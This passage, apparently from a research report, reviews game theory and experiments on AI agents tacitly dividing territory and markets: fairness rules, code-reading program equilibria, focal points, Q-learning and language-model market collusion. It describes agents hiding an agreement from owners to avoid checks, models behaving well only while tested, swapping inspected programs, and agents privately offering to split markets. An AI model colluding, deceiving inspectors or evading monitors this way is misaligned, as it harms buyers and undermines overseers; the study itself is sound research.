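In its example, one system offers a division of territory, and the two go to war if the other refuses. Suppose A offers 60–40, because that matches the odds of a fight, but B has a rule of refusing anything below 45. They fight, and can expect only 50 for A and 30 for B, so both would have done better with either 60–40 or 55–45. Refusing leaves B worse off in this case, but the rule may benefit B overall because parties that turn down unfair offers are harder to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a system could acquire such a rule from evolution-like training, from imitating people, or from a race in which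 each side tries to commit first.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, reduce the problem to a game in which two players each choose one of two options. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. A rule that maximises the total picks the first option, since 5 is more than 4. A rule that favours the worse-off player picks the second. A rule that maximises the product of the two payoffs recommends choosing by a coin toss that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Each rule treats the players impartially, but two systems that follow different rules can end up with nothing. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, all impartial rules would recommend the same coin toss.

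When parties follow different rules of fairness, one can also see a breach in an action that the other considers fair. In a second game, two agents on a grid can collect some coins only together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also take certain other coins alone. Under a rule that favours equality, the disadvantaged agent may occasionally take one of those. An agent whose rule only maximises the total would count that as defection and, if it punishes defection, would retaliate. Stastny and colleagues found that common learning methods failed to cooperate in games of this kind, and that agents able to switch between rules cooperated significantly more. However, a system that will adopt its counterpart's idea of fairness can be pushed towards whichever idea benefits the counterpart most.

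People differ in this way too. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42 to 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

Greater intelligence may not remove the disagreement. Any common rule two systems could adopt favours one of them, so choosing the rule is another bargaining problem, and so is choosing how to choose it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down". It concedes that many systems may be reasonable enough to arrive at a shared rule, but does not estimate how many would not. It argues that developers are better placed than their systems to solve the problem, because the developers are still unsure which rule would favour them. They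 could coordinate on rewards and training environments to make separate systems compatible, or build a single joint system. The Center leans towards the joint system on altruistic grounds, but sees at least weak reasons why developers might prefer separate ones.

Lin and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself. Systems tend to do well against counterparts like those in their training, so results from identical agents are a poor guide to how separately built rivals would behave.

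### Guarantors and programs that read each other's code

The gunslingers would leave each other alone if an effective sheriff punished whoever shot first. In the five-round example, A gains 130 by breaking its promise after round one, so a guarantor that could impose a larger penalty would make the promise believable. For AI systems, the guarantor might be a court, the operator of a shared platform or a company that owns both systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that, according to standard theories of international relations, wars recur mainly because there is no reliable way to commit to peace.

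A guarantor is of little use to parties if it would want to stop their agreement. Firms cannot ask a court to uphold an illegal market division. Similarly, two AI agents that agree to stay out of each other's files to avoid being checked have to hide the agreement from the owner, who could otherwise enforce it.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to make promises credible without a guarantor. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player instead submits a program that reads the other program's code before acting. A program called CliqueBot cooperates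 if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If one switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. This is a program equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its program alone.

The idea carries over to Lin and colleagues' market. Suppose a program sells only its own firm's cheaper product when the rival runs the same program, and otherwise competes openly in both markets. Two firms running this program earn $1,800 each, and a firm that switches to another program earns at most about $1,444. The division therefore holds even in a single round, where the discount factor is zero. Two programs could also divide a market this way without exchanging offers or any other messages.

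CliqueBot defects if the other program differs from it by even one character. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies more flexible programs. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees the other's cooperation. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. A theorem in logic shows that both find the proof they need, even though each proof seems to depend on the other. Other pairings are harder to predict. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect, and Duclaux and colleagues showed only in 2026 that DupocBot always exploits it.

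A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program to see what it would do. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates immediately. If that probability is one in ten, the chain is about ten steps long on average. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process no longer ends reliably.

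Programs that can read each other's code can sustain as wide a range of payoffs as the folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated game. The parties therefore still have to choose among many possible divisions, and two independently written programs may require different ones.

Similar devices could help when the sides hold private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe programs that reveal such information only under agreed conditions, and prove that in some circumstances this allows efficient agreements without a mediator. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that highly capable AI systems could let the other side examine copies of them until it understood their commitments. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, which would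 merge their interests instead of dividing territory.

### Why inspection may not be enough

All these remedies assume that the inspected program is the one that will act. An AI system could hand over a cooperative program and run a different one, and nothing in the inspected program would reveal the switch. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without code-reading, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

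Partial information about an opponent can still make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues had eight short programs play the prisoner's dilemma with varying amounts of information about which program they faced. In one setting, the programs required 80 percent confidence before cooperating, and the information concerned how their opponents behave. When that information removed 47 percent of their uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty could cooperate only with complete information. The sharpness of the jump between 47 and 48 percent depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, and the programs are far simpler than any language model.

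Genuine code may also be of little help when it consists of a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can currently tell from the weights whether a model will respect a boundary, let alone prove it, and Duclaux and colleagues describe closing this gap as future work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead has language models read an opponent's code and infer what it means. This removes the need for formal proof, but also the protection that proof gave DupocBot. Simulating a copy of the model avoids the need to interpret its code, but only shows how the copy behaves in the situations tried, and a model that can recognise a test may respect the boundary only while being tested.

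Inspecting a model also doesn't show how its replacement will behave. A developer can retrain or replace a system without asking whether it had an understanding with anyone, and the new version may not know that a boundary existed. If the replacement is also stronger, the other party is back in B's position after round one, facing a rival that is now more likely to win and is no longer bound by earlier promises. A treaty between states usually survives a change of government because the state remains responsible for it. Nobody has that responsibility for an unstated division between two AI models unless their developers take it on.

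## Experiments on choosing the same boundary without talking

Firms with equal costs must choose the same boundary and then take different sides of it to divide two markets without talking. Because language models resemble one another, they can more easily choose the same boundary, but they have more difficulty taking different sides.

### Finding the same line

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate often agree by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random guesses would match one time in a hundred, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Two parties looking for a border can likewise settle on a river, even if it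 divides the land unfairly, as long as each expects the other to notice the river.

Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models notice the same things as people and as each other. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. One instruction was to pick an answer, and another was to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and complete agreement scores 5.

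| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any answer | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match your partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any answer | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match your partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within each family, the models matched one another about as well as people did, or better. But they also agreed when nobody had asked them to. Trying to match raised the human score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, and little from working out what a partner would choose. Models with different habits have less basis for agreement, and when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions.

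The models did worst where people relied on culture or common sense. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list. From a list of years, people guessing a partner's choice mostly named 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item, which works only if the partner sees the list in the same order.

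People and models can therefore choose different focal points. A group that was half people and half GPT-oss-120B runs scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Telling the models to answer like someone from the city raised their agreement with one another to the human level or above.

### Taking different sides of it

Two parties may both see a river as the obvious border and still not know which of them gets the east bank. Biologists study disputes like this with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two contestants for a prize each either fight or yield. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) takes its payoffs for the game from a 1976 paper by John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker.

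Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. If both contestants fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. If one fights and the other yields, the one that fights takes the whole prize. If both yield, each gets 2.

If nothing distinguishes the contestants, the only Nash equilibrium in which both follow the same rule is a mixed one, where each fights with probability 0.4. Against such an opponent, fighting earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 on average, and yielding earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither choice is better. Both contestants fight in 16% of encounters, which lowers their average payoff to 1.2 from the 2 they would get by sharing.

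Maynard Smith showed that they can do better by following a convention: fight if you were there first, otherwise yield. If each contestant is first half the time, it gets 4 in half its encounters and nothing in the rest, which averages 2. Nobody gets hurt. The convention also resists invaders. In a population that follows it, a newcomer with another rule does worse:

| Newcomer's rule | Payoff when it was there first | Payoff when the other was there first | Average |
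|---|---|---|---|
| Fight if first, otherwise yield | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fight | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Never fight | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When owners fight and intruders yield, neither side gains by changing its behavior. According to *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, this rule stays stable even if contestants are rarely owners, as long as they have some chance of being one.

The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, under which the owner always gives way to the intruder, so these payoffs don't explain why being first should win. Being first works as a convention because both sides can usually tell who was there first, and it loses its value if they often can't. Suppose that when they disagree about this, half the time both believe they were first and fight, and half the time both believe they were second and yield. They then average −0.5 in those encounters. If they disagree in more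 than 32% of encounters, following the convention earns less than the mixed equilibrium. Software agents should often be able to keep disagreements below that level, since file histories and account logs record who arrived when.

### Why likeness helps with matching and hurts with dividing

Suppose two copies of a model choose independently among K options, each picking option k with probability p<sub>k</sub>. They pick the same option with probability p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + … + p<sub>K</sub>². This probability is 1 if both always choose the same option, and it is always at least 1/K. With two options, the copies therefore choose differently at most half the time, however capable the model is.

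Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) derived this limit in *Theory of Scene* and tested it on pairs of agents running the same model, Qwen3.5-35B. Each pair had ten steps to collect eight items, and the two agents chose simultaneously without exchanging messages. In some tasks, they collected an item only if both chose it in the same step. In others, they collected it only if exactly one of them chose it. Agents that simply reasoned about the scene and acted completed 96.7% of the tasks that required them to choose the same item and 40.7% of those that required them to divide the items.

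When each agent predicted its partner's move, success at dividing rose to 72.7%, but success at meeting fell to 86.7%. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet and only about 30% of the time when they had to divide. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball goes for the blue one, and the copy is likely to choose blue too.

Yuan and colleagues also showed one agent the list of items in reverse. Without any prediction, each agent headed for the top of its own list, so success at dividing rose to 94.7% and success at meeting fell to zero. Different viewpoints can help agents stay apart but can also prevent them from seeing a common boundary.

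*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes similar behaviour in less artificial settings. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that could talk to each other had to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

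Agents also behaved the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. They all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which cut their rewards sharply. A division of markets could fail in the same way. In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm that enters its rival's market alone makes $2,000 that round. If two copies enter at once, each selling 20 units in the other's market, each makes $1,400, less than the $1,444 it would earn in open competition. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

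An agent that recognised the other as its copy might hold back, knowing that the copy would probably enter too. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint payoff, −1 the worst, and 0 the payoff from the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they cooperated to some extent although each would have gained by defecting.

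The same knowledge did not help most of them choose different actions, and several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded doing so. Results varied when interests partly conflicted. In "battle of the sexes", both players want to match but each prefers a different option. One small Google model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. In chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, most models scored near zero, although Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did well. High scores in chicken are hard to interpret because they measure joint payoffs. In the Hawk-Dove example above, two agents that both yield collect a total of 4, the same as a fighter and a yielder.

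### Conventions in larger groups

When agents meet repeatedly, their shared history can give them a focal point they lacked at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two agents were paired at random and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

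Groups of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, and three of the models took about 15 rounds to do so. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The choice of letter was not random, even when individual agents began without a preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and about 56% by their third, because they reacted differently to success and failure with M than with Q.

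Ashery and colleagues overturned conventions by adding agents that always chose the rejected letter. Depending on the model and the letter, the whole group switched once these agents made up between 2% and 67% of it. Boundaries might be harder to shift, because everyone in the letter game gains by following whatever the others do, whereas an invader that always fights in Hawk-Dove earns only 0.5.

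De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed both memory and reward. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again. For most of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and β measures the pull of the majority. If 60% of a large group hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. At β = 3 it does so about 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

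Larger groups need a stronger tendency to follow the majority to reach full agreement, but in most models this tendency weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and attributes these limits to perception. Its agents followed a 75-to-25 majority in groups of any size, but had trouble recognising a slim majority in a long list.

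Both convention studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither asked agents to take different sides. After the second study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026, De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study showed a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. If every agent copies the majority's choice of territory, they all end up in the same place. Conformity would help them divide territory only if they converged on a rule such as "whoever was there first keeps it", under which owners and intruders act differently.

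A strategy that helps agents match each other's choices can also keep them from dividing territory. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. That works well for matching with changing partners, but if two agents trying to divide two territories both switch after a collision, they collide again. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agents, which revised their choices in the same way after each collision.

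### What can settle who takes which side

Two agents can divide a task without talking if they have different labels and use them in the same way. Yuan and colleagues called one agent Leader and the other Follower, and set the model to always choose its most likely output. Without a shared rule for using the labels, the agents completed none of the dividing tasks in the scenario tested. The researchers then used a prompt that told each agent to work out a division from the scene and take the part that its role indicated. With that prompt, pairs without labels succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for pairs labelled A0 and A1 and 100% for pairs labelled Leader and Follower. But the researchers wrote the rule, and the agents were teammates with no reason to break it. Rivals would have to arrive at a rule themselves and might disagree about which label deserves the better share.

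Labels may also explain some of the best scores in Sinishaw and colleagues' games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when it had to choose differently from its copy. In a game with two options, two agents choosing independently with the same probabilities could not score close to that, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but the researchers queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2.

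Location can also help players agree on a division. Aharon and colleagues used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board with valuable discs scattered over it. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to itself or to the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Each player would like more discs, but both can use a disc's distance from the two squares to judge who should have it.

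Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When GPT-oss-120B replaced one of the people and played against the recorded choices of the others, the total rose to about 61. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, it was only about 47. A program that always gave each disc to the nearer player did better than either model, scoring a total of 66 or 76 depending on which side it played. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost about 42. The larger model therefore did well with partly conflicting interests when there was a clear boundary on the board. Its partners were people, however, so these results don't show whether two models would divide the board as well.

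Agents can also separate by leaving each area to whoever worked there first. This was not possible in the experiment where 18 agents chose the same branch name, because they had all started at once. Anthropic also had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a game in a shared codebase. Agents running two older models often edited the same files and abandoned much of the conflicting work. With the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent kept largely to files it had written itself, which avoided most conflicts. These agents could talk on a forum, so some of the separation may have come from explicit deals. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, so separation was not the only arrangement that worked.

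Differences in strength can show each party which area to take, as differences in production costs do in simulated markets, but they may also weaken the incentive to hold back. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varied the gap between two LLM agents' valuations. While the gap was small, the agents behaved alike and one of them passed up short-term gains. Once the gap was large enough, they abruptly began to act differently, but each was essentially choosing whatever benefited it most in the short term.

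## Simulated markets in which AI agents divide products and customers

Agents in a simulated market pursue only profit, so any division of the market has to come from what they learn about selling. Researchers have seen simple learning programs divide such markets without any representation of a rival, and have seen language models, which can reason about the rival in writing, do the same.

### Programs that learn from their own profits

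In Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and updates that estimate whenever it takes the action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, gave this method to two firms selling the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a label that both firms can see, and the firm that quotes the lower price for that label makes the sale. In the basic version every buyer would pay up to 12.5, so the labels carry no useful information and only sort the buyers into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal segments.

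The programs choose among 200 prices and have no record of what either firm charged before. They experiment less as a run goes on, and the run ends once no price has changed for 100,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each number of segments, and their latest version, from August 2026, gives these results:

| Share of segments in which | 1 segment | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
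| One firm is cheaper, at any price | 0% | 92.6% | 88.8% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| One firm is cheaper, and buyers pay at least half of what they would be willing to pay | 0% | 46.3% | 26.6% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| Both charge the same, and buyers pay at least half of what they would be willing to pay | 76.8% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

When the market had a single segment, the firms could collude only by sharing it, but when there were more, they mostly colluded by each taking some segments and leaving the rest to their rival.

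The first row overstates how much territory the firms protected, because it counts every segment where the firms' prices differed. With 16 segments, about 59% of all segments had one cheaper firm charging less than a quarter of what buyers would have paid, so those buyers got a bargain. The second row measures division better, and it is highest with two segments.

Dividing the buyers more finely made the firms compete harder. Xu and colleagues measure this with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. When the most a buyer would pay ranged from 5 to 20, the index was 0.74 if the firms could not tell buyers apart and 0.26 if they could sort them into 16 segments. They also ran 16 separate markets, each with its own pair of programs, and the index was 0.61. Better information about buyers therefore explains about a quarter of the fall, and the rest came from having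 one pair of programs handle all the segments.

The remaining collusion was mostly in the segments where buyers were willing to pay the most. Byford and Gans suggested that firms might do the opposite, leaving a very valuable market open to everyone and dividing the less valuable ones.

These results also differ from Bernheim and Whinston's theory of rational firms, which predicts that extra markets never weaken collusion and that profits in different markets rise together. In the simulations, collusion fell as the number of segments grew, and high prices in some segments coincided with low prices in others.

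The programs could not have used threats, because they had no memory of what the rival had done. When Xu and colleagues let them remember the previous round's prices, they colluded much less. If threats had been sustaining the division, memory should have increased collusion, although it also gave the programs many more situations to learn about.

Collusion was stronger when buyers from every segment came in every round. In that case, more than half of the segments had a single seller earning over half of what buyers would pay. Each firm had a steady income from its own segments instead of waiting for one of its buyers to turn up. The firms split the market least often when it had three segments, which two firms cannot divide evenly.

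### How learning errors hold a division together

A program charges some price to a buyer and then updates its estimate for that price in that buyer's segment:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next buyer's segment)

Xu and colleagues set α, the speed of learning, at 0.15 and δ, the discount factor, at 0.95. Suppose a firm loses a sale in a segment that its rival controls, so its profit is zero, and the next buyer comes from one of the firm's own segments, where its highest estimate is 20. The update then moves the estimate for the losing price towards 0.95 × 20 = 19. The firm's profits in its own segments thus give a high estimate to a price that never sells.

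Undercutting the rival might be more profitable than the program estimates, but the program corrects its estimate only when it undercuts. That estimate may date from when both firms were slashing prices, and it stops being updated as random trials die out. The firm therefore keeps conceding the segment even without any threat from its rival.

Splitting is also easier to reach than sharing. According to Xu and colleagues, the programs undercut each other until low prices are no longer attractive, and then both jump to higher ones. They must choose the same price to share a segment at a high price, but only need different prices to split.

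In another version, one firm could distinguish 16 kinds of buyer while the other had to charge everyone the same price. The better-informed firm left many of the highest-paying buyers to its rival and charged its own buyers, on average, only 34% of what they would have paid. The rival then had little reason to cut its price, because its best possible change would have gained it only 0.47 a round. The better-informed firm earned less than its rival (2.10 a round against 2.24), though it could have gained 4.24 in a single round by changing its prices. Xu and colleagues call the strategy bait and restraint, and say the program learns it without understanding why it works.

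*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* finds a related mechanism in online advertising. Two advertisers can bid for three search terms: the first advertiser's brand name, the second's, and a neutral term. A winning ad is always clicked in searches for the advertiser's own brand name, 60% of the time in searches for the neutral term, and 20% in searches for the rival's name. The winner pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if nobody else bids. Bidding on all three terms is best whatever the rival does. The advertisers' Q-learning programs choose only which terms to bid on.

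In 18 of 50 simulations, each advertiser learned to stay out of the auction for the other's brand name. In more than half, both learned to bid on everything. An advertiser earns 0.6 a round on average when they split the brand names and 0.3 when both bid on everything. An advertiser that breaks the split gains only about 0.03, because few people who search for its rival's name click on its ad, but the rival loses about 0.33.

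The split breaks down and re-forms repeatedly, through what the paper calls spontaneous coupling:

1. While both programs stay out of each other's auctions, each one's estimate for staying out is high, because its rival is staying out too.
2. A random trial shows one program that bidding on the rival's name pays slightly more, so it starts doing that.
3. The rival's income collapses, and it goes back to bidding on everything.
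4. With both competing, the estimates for competing fall. The programs now rarely try staying out, so the estimates for that remain high.
5. Staying out again has the highest estimate, and both programs withdraw at about the same time.

To an observer, this would look like a breach, a punishment and a reconciliation, although neither program has a record of the breach or responds to it as one. Two firms that understood the situation could hold the same boundary by threatening open competition at any discount factor above 0.1, so the division alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

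The cycle disappears if the programs learn after each round what every other choice would have earned, because they then update all their estimates equally often. A language model can calculate some of those earnings, and if it does, this kind of error should be less persistent than in Q-learning.

### Language models selling two products

Lin and colleagues tested six models in their two-product market: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. All six were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

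Each agent saw the prices and its own quantities, market shares and profits for up to the last 15 rounds, but not its rival's costs or profits. It also read two files it had written in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights, and rewrote both whenever it chose new quantities. It could keep lessons from more than 15 rounds back only in these files.

Lin and colleagues use one measure for division and another for harm to buyers. The measure of division is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a single seller. In the Nash equilibrium, one firm sells 64% of a product and the other 36%, so the index is 0.54.

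The consumer surplus ratio is buyers' surplus divided by what it would be in the Nash equilibrium. A ratio below 1 means buyers are worse off than under open competition. If the firms divided the products and each charged the monopoly price of $70, the ratio would be 0.67.

Lin and colleagues present one run, between two copies of GPT-4.1, as textbook collusion. In that run, the index reached 1.0 in both markets and the ratio was about 0.73. If both firms produced the same amount, this corresponds to 62 or 63 units of each product, close to the 60 that would have maximised their profits.

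The two measures can diverge because a firm can have a market to itself and still produce too much. Lin and colleagues found that many of the models divided the markets effectively, but only a few also restricted output at buyers' expense.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in which firms with unequal costs divided the products in all ten runs, often in proportions of about 80 to 5. If each firm makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 5 of the other, both products sell for $57.50, compared with $63 under open competition. Each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than the $1,444 it would have made by competing. The concentration index is still 0.89, so someone looking only at market shares would conclude that the firms had colluded, even though buyers were paying less.

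Lin and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They ran GPT-4.1 five times at each of three temperatures for each set of costs. Both measures differed from their Nash levels by more than chance would explain.

GPT-4.1 agents also split the market in a run with a much smaller cost gap, where each firm made one product for $49 and the other for $50. Under open competition, each firm would have made about 35 units of its cheaper product and 33 of the other, so the $1 difference gave it almost no reason to give up a product, though it could use the difference to decide which one to keep.

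### What kept the firms apart

If each firm made the product that cost it less, the firms would specialise in different products in every run with unequal costs, whether the gap was $10 or $1. An agent could follow this rule without considering its rival. The prompt also pointed towards the rule by advising agents that producing very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified when its costs were high.

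Ordinary losses could also start the separation. The prompt included a warning that making more than 100 units in total would lose money. If each firm begins with 50 units of each product, both products sell for $50, and each firm earns nothing on the one that costs it $50 to make. If one firm then drops that product, the product's price rises to $75, which gives the rival good reason to concentrate on it. Some of the agents' notes fit this account. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that it was advisable to leave a market when total supply kept the price below cost.

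Agents never re-entered a market once its price had recovered. Losses cannot explain this, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to an expectation of retaliation. The restraint is more striking because the prompt encouraged agents to keep testing changes of 15 to 20 units in either direction. An agent that tried this in the market it had left would have discovered the profit available there.

The agents' notes support more than one explanation. A GPT-4.1 agent that had one market almost to itself reminded itself to watch for its competitor's re-entry there or "sudden retaliation/expansion" in the other market, so it was at least considering how its rival might react. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent wrote that its rival had cut output of a product the agent had abandoned, that this made re-entry profitable, and that complete specialisation might not be best in the long run. It did not mention retaliation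 as a reason to stay away. Lin and colleagues chose these notes as examples, so they don't show how common each line of thought was. A model's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice.

Equal costs are a harder test because they give no obvious way to divide the market. Lin and colleagues ran all six models with equal costs and report that GPT-4.1 again produced significantly more concentrated markets than the Nash equilibrium predicts. But with equal costs, the equilibrium index is exactly 0.5, the lowest value possible with two firms, so any lasting imbalance pushes the average above it. A significant result on this measure is therefore weak evidence of division. The consumer surplus ratio is more informative because it can move in either direction.

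The notes also raise doubts about how well the agents understood their position. In an equal-cost run, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent planned to watch whether its rival was "attempting coordination or market division". In the same notes, it proposed raising its output of one product to between 90 and 95 units. Even as the only seller, it would have earned at most $450 at that level, compared with $1,250 at 50 units. An agent that misjudged its best output by that much could easily have missed the $200 available in its rival's market.

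Lin and colleagues did not force a firm to re-enter a market it had left, so their results cannot show whether the division meets the enforcement requirement that Tran and Yu set for collusion. A direct test would be to make one firm sell 20 units in the market it had left and see whether its rival expands there, enters the other market or carries on as before.

### Newer models and mixed pairs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times. They graded each run by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their Nash levels.

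Of the 90 runs, 50% were classified as severe collusion, 21% as strong, 18% as moderate and 11% as mild. With costs of $40 and $50, a run could count as severe if one firm put about 84% of its output into a single product, compared with 64% in the Nash equilibrium, so the severe category includes firms that had not completely left the second market. The concentration index averaged about 0.8, so these newer models often specialised heavily without dividing the products as completely as in the GPT-4.1 run.

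Mixing models did not prevent the split. Mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on the scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe, and identical pairs averaged 3.0. This answers the objection to Lin and colleagues' design that a division might occur only between copies with identical habits. But it does not show that the agents understood one another, because the split could also arise if each firm simply favoured its cheaper product, whichever model ran the other firm.

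Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also added a written ban on collusion and market division to the agents' prompts. Severe cases fell only slightly, to 44%. The agents may have ignored the ban or not regarded specialising in their cheaper product as a violation. When the researchers introduced a monitor that fined firms and sometimes suspended them, severe cases fell to 5.6%. The monitor looked for patterns in quantities and market shares, so it could fine a firm just as easily for responding to its own costs as for keeping to an understanding with other firms.

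### Offers to divide and markets with more sellers

Private messages make some agents' intentions much easier to see. In a pricing game that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one of them warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and openly offered to divide the market, saying it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". The explicit agreement they had reached by round 3, however, was on minimum prices.

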